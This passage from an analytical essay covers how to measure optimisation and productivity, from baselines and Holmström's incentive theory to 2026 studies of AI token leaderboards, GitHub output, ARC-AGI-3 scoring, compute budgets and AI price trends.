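Using one baseline for the whole period fixes this, but the baseline goes out of date. Suppose a company produces forecasts so accurate that the chance of matching them without its method is 1 in 1,024. Someone then releases free software that raises this chance to 1 in 4. The forecasts still score 10 bits on the old baseline, but the company's method now adds only 2. The measurer can update the baseline without rewarding loops if they rescore both the start and the end of the period on the new one and make sure that the company didn't cause the baseline to change.

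### Outcomes that the scored party can add

As the digit printer example showed, adding bad outcomes can double the number of bits achieved but doesn't affect the net change, which is the difference between two scores. Someone can still inflate the net change by adding outcomes that rank between the starting point and the result. Moving from X4 to X6 is normally a net change of 1 bit. If eight extra outcomes rank between X4 and X6, the number at least as good as the starting point rises from 4 to 12, and the number at least as good as the result stays at 2. The net change becomes log₂(12/2), or about 2.6 bits.

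A consultant can make their own proposal look more impressive by adding several options to the list they give a client that are slightly better than the current arrangement but worse than the proposal.

To prevent this, somebody else should set the list before the work starts and weight each outcome by its baseline probability, so that options nobody would have chosen add almost nothing. But a list set in advance leaves out good results that nobody thought of. If a process reaches an unlisted X8 that is better than X7, the measurer can treat X8 as equal to X7 and give it 3 bits, or give it an infinite score because its baseline probability was zero. Reserving some probability for unlisted results avoids this choice, but the score then depends on a guess about how much to reserve. Reserving 1 in 1,000 gives X8 about 10 bits, and reserving 1 in a million gives it about 20.

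### A baseline that the scored party can worsen

If the tidying robot from earlier locks out the cleaner who comes on half of all days, its score rises from at most 1 bit to 11, although the room is no tidier. A process can also raise its score by making the starting point worse. If it lowers the state from X4 to X1 before anyone records the starting point, its score for reaching X6 rises from 1 bit to 1.8.

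The measurer should therefore record the starting point before the process can affect it, and estimate the baseline from similar cases that the process can't reach, such as rooms in other houses. But early records become less relevant with time, and comparison cases cost money and never match exactly.

Comparing people with each other can also create the problem it was meant to solve. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, the economist Bengt Holmström (2016) explains that comparing workers' results helps to separate effort from luck, since the workers face many of the same conditions. But he warns that comparing people who work together can damage cooperation or lead them to collude. For example, a salesperson judged against colleagues can score better by hiding useful information from them.

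### When it makes sense to count work

Sometimes effort is a better guide than the result. Suppose a factory has a 1% chance of a serious accident each year, and regular inspections would halve it. A year without an accident scores only about 0.014 bits, whether or not anyone inspected the factory. Over 200 years, we would expect two accidents without inspections and one with them, so nobody can judge the inspector by waiting for results. Counting properly conducted inspections is much more informative. Kennelly makes a similar point about deliberately overloading servers to test them. The tests don't answer any user's query, but without them faults would go unnoticed and the service would eventually get worse.

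Results can also depend heavily on luck. The best of 1,000 random draws averages only 1 bit more than the best of 500, and single results vary by much more than that. An employer who sees one result can therefore hardly tell whether the searcher made 1,000 draws or 500, but could tell immediately from a reliable record of the number of draws.

Holmström's informativeness principle gives a general rule for when to use such a record. An extra piece of information is worth including in a contract if, and only if, it reveals something about what the worker did that the existing measure doesn't. An imperfect record of effort can therefore be worth using alongside the result. If the record of draws is perfect, the result adds no information about what the searcher did, and paying for it only rewards luck. The slides for Holmström's lecture recommend a fixed wage when the employer can verify what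 the worker does, because it protects the worker from risk.

Counting effort is a good way to measure progress only when each unit of effort has a known, stable yield. If a lock checks only the whole password, trying twice as many different passwords doubles the chance of success, so the number of tries is a fair measure. It stops being fair if the password is on a note under the keyboard, because someone who keeps guessing still scores higher than someone who reads the note.

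A measure of effort must also be hard to fake. Typing the same wrong password 1,000 times is no more useful than typing it once, so the measure must count only different passwords. Holmström gives the example of the American bank Wells Fargo, where strong financial incentives led some managers to sell phony accounts to increase their bonuses. An account was supposed to show that a customer wanted the bank's services, but staff could open one without the customer's involvement.

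If a result can be measured but arrives late, the employer can postpone part of the payment instead of measuring effort. Holmström argues that pay should depend on information that arrives later, and criticises firms in the 1990s for letting executives sell their share options so quickly. The drawback is that workers have to wait, and some of what happens in the meantime is beyond their control.

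### Paying for one task among several

Even an accurate measure of useful results can cause waste if it covers only part of a job. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the example of paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. The pay might make teachers work harder, but critics feared that they would neglect pupils' curiosity and creative thinking to focus on what the tests measure. Similarly, factory workers paid per item may neglect quality or damage the machines.

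Their model assumes that attention to one task leaves less for the others, and that people are willing to do some work without a bonus. A building contractor, for example, might be willing to work eight hours a day for a fixed wage and divide the time however the client asks. The client can measure how fast the contractor works, but not how carefully. Suppose the value of a day's work is the number of hours spent on speed multiplied by the number spent on care. Four hours of each are worth 16. If the client offers a bonus for speed alone, the contractor may work ten hours but will spend them all on speed, so the day's work is worth 10 × 0 = 0.

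Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage is best in this case, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk. They assume that a job done without any care is worthless, as in the example. More generally, the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the incentives should be for other tasks that compete with it for attention. But there is more reason to reward a measurable task if the tasks help each other, such as when teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach creative thinking.

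This supports paying people for their time, but not counting their activity. A fixed wage doesn't go up when someone looks busier, so it passes the waste test. Payment by the hour fails it if the worker can add hours that achieve nothing. But a fixed wage gives people no financial reason to do more than they would anyway.

An employer can sometimes keep strong incentives by dividing the work. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend giving the tasks that are easiest to measure to one person and the rest to another. The first person can earn bonuses without neglecting other tasks, while the second receives a fixed wage. This works only if the tasks can be separated, which is difficult when the same lesson teaches both spelling and creative writing.

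Some of the evidence fits their theory. Electronics firms were more likely to use their own sales staff rather than independent agents where each person's sales were hard to measure. In fast-food chains, franchise owners kept at least 90% of their sales revenue after royalties, while managers of similar company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit bonus for sales or profit. Franchise owners also benefit if the business becomes more valuable, so they have a reason to look after it as well as to sell more. These patterns don't prove the theory, since firms may have other reasons for their choices.

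## Activity, cost and results in measuring AI systems

Measurements of AI systems in 2026 mostly count effort, activity or results. Activity here means intermediate products, such as lines of code, which may not lead to anything useful. A result is something people wanted, such as working software.

### Ranking staff by tokens

AI models read and write text in tokens, which AI companies use to track usage and set prices. The number of tokens an employee uses therefore measures effort, like the size of an electricity bill. Judging employees by this number rewards waste, because anyone can raise it by giving an AI agent a pointless task.

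Amazon employees built a dashboard called KiroRank, which ranked colleagues by their activity on the company's AI coding platform. The Financial Times found that some workers ran needless tasks to climb the rankings, which raised Amazon's cloud costs, according to The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks*. The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards* reports that token counts officially played no part in performance reviews, but one employee told the newspaper that managers were looking at them.

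Amazon closed the dashboard in May 2026 and now counts "normalized deployments", meaning AI-generated code that is useful, though somebody still has to decide which code qualifies. In guidance published that October, Amazon warned engineers that token counts, AI adoption rates and code changes can all give an incomplete picture of productivity. According to Business Today's *Amazon says using more AI does not make engineers more productive*, Amazon also told them that it is "a finding, not a failing" if AI tools don't help with their work.

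Meta had a similar leaderboard, which ranked the 250 heaviest users and gave them titles such as "Token Legend". Meta's staff used about 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, and the top user used 281 billion. Meta shut the leaderboard down within days, citing a data leak (People Matters, *Meta launches AI leaderboard to track employees, then shuts it down*), so the closure isn't evidence of waste. The accounts from Amazon are better evidence of waste, although they rely partly on unnamed employees and don't show what share of the tokens achieved nothing.

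Encouraging heavy use can make sense while people learn what the tools can do. The Week's *Tokenmaxxing* quotes Sonya Huang, a partner at the investment firm Sequoia Capital, who thinks everyone should be using AI heavily because it will change how people work. Token counts also help with budgeting. Mint's *Amazon tells staff to stop using AI just to use AI* reports that by April, Uber had already spent more than its annual budget for Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool. But a company that treats tokens as a cost should prefer the employee who gets the same result with fewer of them.

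### From writing code to useful software

Programming tools record several stages between writing code and publishing software. Programmers save a set of related changes as a commit, then propose adding them to a project in a pull request, which other people can review. A published version of the software is called a release.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compares each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week one year earlier. Developers from the same year would have been a worse baseline because many were using AI privately.

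Commits rose by 40% when developers adopted a tool that suggests code as they type. The total increase reached 140% when they also used agents that write code alongside them, and 180% when they added agents that work alone. The table shows the combined effect of all three kinds of tool on each stage, and a way to raise each count without improving the software.

| What the study counts | Level with AI, relative to no AI | How to raise the count without better software |
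|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times | Write the same function at greater length |
| Files touched | 3.9 times | Spread one change over more files |
| Commits | 2.8 times | Save the same work in smaller pieces |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times | Split one proposal into several |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times | Make trivial changes to other projects |
| Releases | 1.3 times | Publish small updates separately |

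Demirer and colleagues think the increase shrinks because people still have to review and publish the code. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI output and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is only 0.25. To see what this means, suppose code and human review matter equally at one stage. The standard formula is then:

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × review⁻³)^(−1/3)

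If code and review both start at 1, output does too. Doubling the code while review stays the same raises output by 21%, and an unlimited amount of code raises it by only 26%. Some of the extra code may also be wordier, which would widen the gap between lines of code and releases even if review were not a bottleneck.

A release is closer to a result than a commit is, but people may not want the software. Demirer and colleagues therefore looked at four software platforms: the Apple App Store, the Google Play Store, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. The number of new apps rose from mid-2025, especially on the Apple and Chrome stores, but changed little on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, didn't rise on any of the four. The share of new apps that failed to reach even a modest audience increased.

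The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them, and the data can't show which. Ratings and downloads are imperfect measures of results because developers can buy fake ones. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, which may be very valuable even if a program has only ten users.

### One company's target

A target for activity gives people a reason to look for loopholes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a mid-sized software company that set such a target. In June 2025, its chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. (A pull request is merged when its changes become part of the project.) Records from 802 developers show that the average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month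 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, which is 2.09 times the earlier level.

That figure includes the effect of everything else that changed at the company over the period. The study's main estimate instead compares each developer's change with that of colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in the same months. By this estimate, AI use raised the number of pull requests by 46%. Two other methods, which compare new users only with developers who hadn't yet adopted AI, put the average increase at about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and his colleagues think these methods underestimate an effect that grows with use. The developers also chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so the size of the effect remains uncertain.

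The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the target doesn't seem to have been met in the easiest way, by splitting each pull request in two. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase.

A developer who introduces a fault and then repairs it gets credit for two pull requests, and this kind of inflation is harder to rule out. After adjusting for other changes, He and colleagues estimate that bug fixes rose to 2.6 times their earlier level, compared with 1.8 times for pull requests of all kinds. They couldn't tell whether the fixes repaired old faults or new ones that AI had introduced. However, soon after an AI-written pull request, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. He and colleagues treat their checks as evidence against gaming, but say the checks don't show the value of the added code.

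The extra pull requests also needed more checking. The number per reviewer roughly doubled. The share that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change didn't increase, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality but doesn't cover faults that nobody has noticed yet.

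Between July 2025 and April 2026, the monthly cost of Claude Code rose about twentyfold, from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose by a factor of about 1.7. The tool's cost per pull request therefore rose about twelvefold, to roughly $19. If all the extra spending went on the extra pull requests, each of those cost about $45. These figures exclude the cost of another AI tool and of engineers' and reviewers' time. Whether $45 is a good price depends on how useful the code is.

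### How ARC-AGI-3 counts actions

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing AI systems. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes one, designed by the ARC Prize Foundation, that scores efficiency as well as success. The system plays a series of games on a grid of coloured cells. It receives no instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal as it plays.

An unfinished level scores zero. For a finished one, *VISTA* (2026) gives the formula in the official scoring program as:

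level score = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

Here a is the number of actions the AI system takes, and h is the number a typical person needs on a first try. Ten people try each game, and h is the action count of the middle player among those who finish the level, or of the slower of the two middle players if an even number finish.

Suppose h is 10. A system that also takes 10 actions scores 100%, one that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 50 scores 4%. Testers stop the system at five times the human number to save money. A system that finishes in 9 actions scores 115%, and so does one that finds a shortcut and finishes in 2. (The formula printed in *ARC-AGI-3* applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 132%, but the text also gives 115% as the maximum.)

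Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the fifth a weight of 5. A system that completes only the first four can score at most 10/15, or 67%, for the game, however few actions it takes.

This score combines result and effort. It doesn't reward wasted moves, because an extra action can only lower the score or leave it unchanged. But it counts only actions that affect the game, not reasoning or the use of software tools. A system can therefore raise its score by using a thousand times as much computation to plan each move, even if it finishes the same levels. The foundation wants to reward planning over trial and error, so it ranks finishing in fewer moves as a better result. Anyone paying for the planning also needs to know its cost, which the benchmark's leaderboard shows on a separate axis.

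People can also do some of the work beforehand, as Deep Blue's programmers did before it played. In early tests, researchers designed harnesses, software that gives a model instructions and tools, around a few of the public games. On a version of another game, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 model scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one. On a third game, it scored 0% both ways. The harness contained a strategy that worked in some games but not others. When the foundation launched the benchmark, it excluded such harnesses from its official scores.

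### Scores that depend on the budget

Even a benchmark that counts only correct answers can reward extra spending. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, reviewed ways to measure performance when a system does better with more money, time or tokens. A score at one reasonable budget is enough if extra spending makes little difference, but if it makes a large difference, the choice of budget can decide which system looks better. For example, one system might solve 40% of problems with a budget of $10 per problem and 45% with $100, while another solves 20% with $10 and 70% with $100.

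One way to use more compute is to make more attempts. METR quotes figures for AlphaCode, an early program-writing system, which solved almost no problems in one try, over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million. Going from a thousand to a million takes about ten doublings, so each doubling added roughly 1.5 percentage points. A reader who sees only the 30% figure can't tell whether the system solves those problems on most attempts or almost none.

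More attempts also help less when correct answers are hard to recognise. METR cites research on problems without an automatic check, where common ways of choosing among answers, such as a majority vote, stopped improving after several hundred attempts. A report should therefore count the problems where at least one attempt was correct separately from those where the system submitted a correct answer.

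For tasks with a clear right answer, one way to combine cost and success is the "cost-of-pass":

cost-of-pass = cost of one attempt / probability that it succeeds

A system that costs $1 per attempt and succeeds 5% of the time has a cost-of-pass of $20. One that costs $6 per attempt and succeeds half the time has a cost-of-pass of $12, so it is cheaper per success despite the higher price per attempt. Dividing the cost per attempt by the success rate in this way assumes that attempts are independent and that checking an answer is free. Unlike efficiency in bits per unit of cost, cost-of-pass doesn't depend on how likely success would be without the system.

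METR's "time horizon" uses human effort to measure difficulty. It is the length of task, in the time people typically take, that an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate. A system may finish a ten-hour task in minutes or use far more computation than a reader would expect, so reports of a horizon must also state the computation budget. METR cites a test by the UK's AI Security Institute that limited systems to 2.5 million tokens, because without the limit they succeeded too often for anyone to calculate a horizon.

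### Price per token and price per task

The difference between effort and results also matters for prices. Customers who pay per token are paying for effort, and the price per token can fall while the price of the result, a completed task, rises. If a new model halves the price per token but uses three times as many tokens, the task costs 50% more, yet the company can still advertise the lower token price.

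*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) combines 21,024 list prices with benchmark scores to estimate how fast AI became cheaper between January 2025 and July 2026. Its main estimate, which compares models of equal capability, is that prices fell about 40% a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 10% to 59%. The average list price of the models on sale rose slightly, so the whole fall comes from better models. Tracking each model's price per token over time shows a fall of only about 7% a year. This misses most of the improvement, because better models usually arrive as new products at prices close to those of older ones.

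That estimate depends on the benchmarks used to measure capability. Six of the nine main benchmarks that Zhu could check behaved differently for models released in different years, possibly because some models had trained on the answers. Such training raises a model's score without making the model more useful, so capability looks cheaper than it is. Leaving out the six benchmarks hardly changed the ranking of the models (the correlation was 0.998), but it did change the gaps between them. Because the price estimate depends on those gaps, one estimate of the annual price fall dropped from 59% to 32%.

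Zhu concludes that the data don't establish any fall in the price of completed tasks at constant capability. One method suggests a fall of about 38% a year and two others suggest rises, but all the confidence intervals include no change. The main problem is that each model's token use per task was measured only once, in July or August 2026. Zhu had to apply that measurement to every earlier month, so the figures can't show whether a model came to use more or fewer tokens per task over time. Zhu has withdrawn a result for completed tasks that appeared in an earlier version of the paper.

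Tasks may still have become much cheaper. Zhu mentions an estimate by Emberson and Roodman of the research group Epoch AI that the price of any given level of performance has fallen by a factor of roughly thirteen each year since 2023. Their estimate tracks the cheapest way to reach each level. Zhu's data on completed tasks cover only 14 of the 87 models they use, too few to test the estimate. Zhu also uses list prices, which miss any change in discounts for large customers.

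### What a report should state

These studies report counts, percentages and prices. None measures bits achieved, which would require calculating how likely a result at least as good would have been otherwise. The software company's rise to 2.09 times its earlier level is about 1.06 doublings, but not 1.06 bits of optimisation, because the number of bits depends on how often similar companies reach 44.3 pull requests per developer without AI. Even a score in bits would measure success at producing pull requests, which may differ from success at producing useful software.

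Whether or not a report uses bits, it should state five things:

- **Ranking:** which results count as better, including whether speed or the number of actions matters.
- **Baseline:** what would have happened without the system, and how the researchers estimated it.
- **Result:** what the system achieved on that ranking, separately from its activity along the way.
- **Number of attempts:** every attempt, including the failures, and how somebody chose the one that counted.
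- **Cost:** computation, experiments, people's time spent checking the output, and any preparation for that particular task.

According to calculations in *ARC-AGI-3*, random play wins the first level of one game 1 time in 355. Suppose an AI system finishes this level on its first attempt. If the ranking counts only finishing, the result scores 8.5 bits against random play, however many actions the system took. A second system finishes the level once in 355 attempts, and its developers publish only the successful one. Random play would have had a 63% chance of winning at least once in that many attempts, so against this fairer baseline the second result scores less than 0.7 bits.
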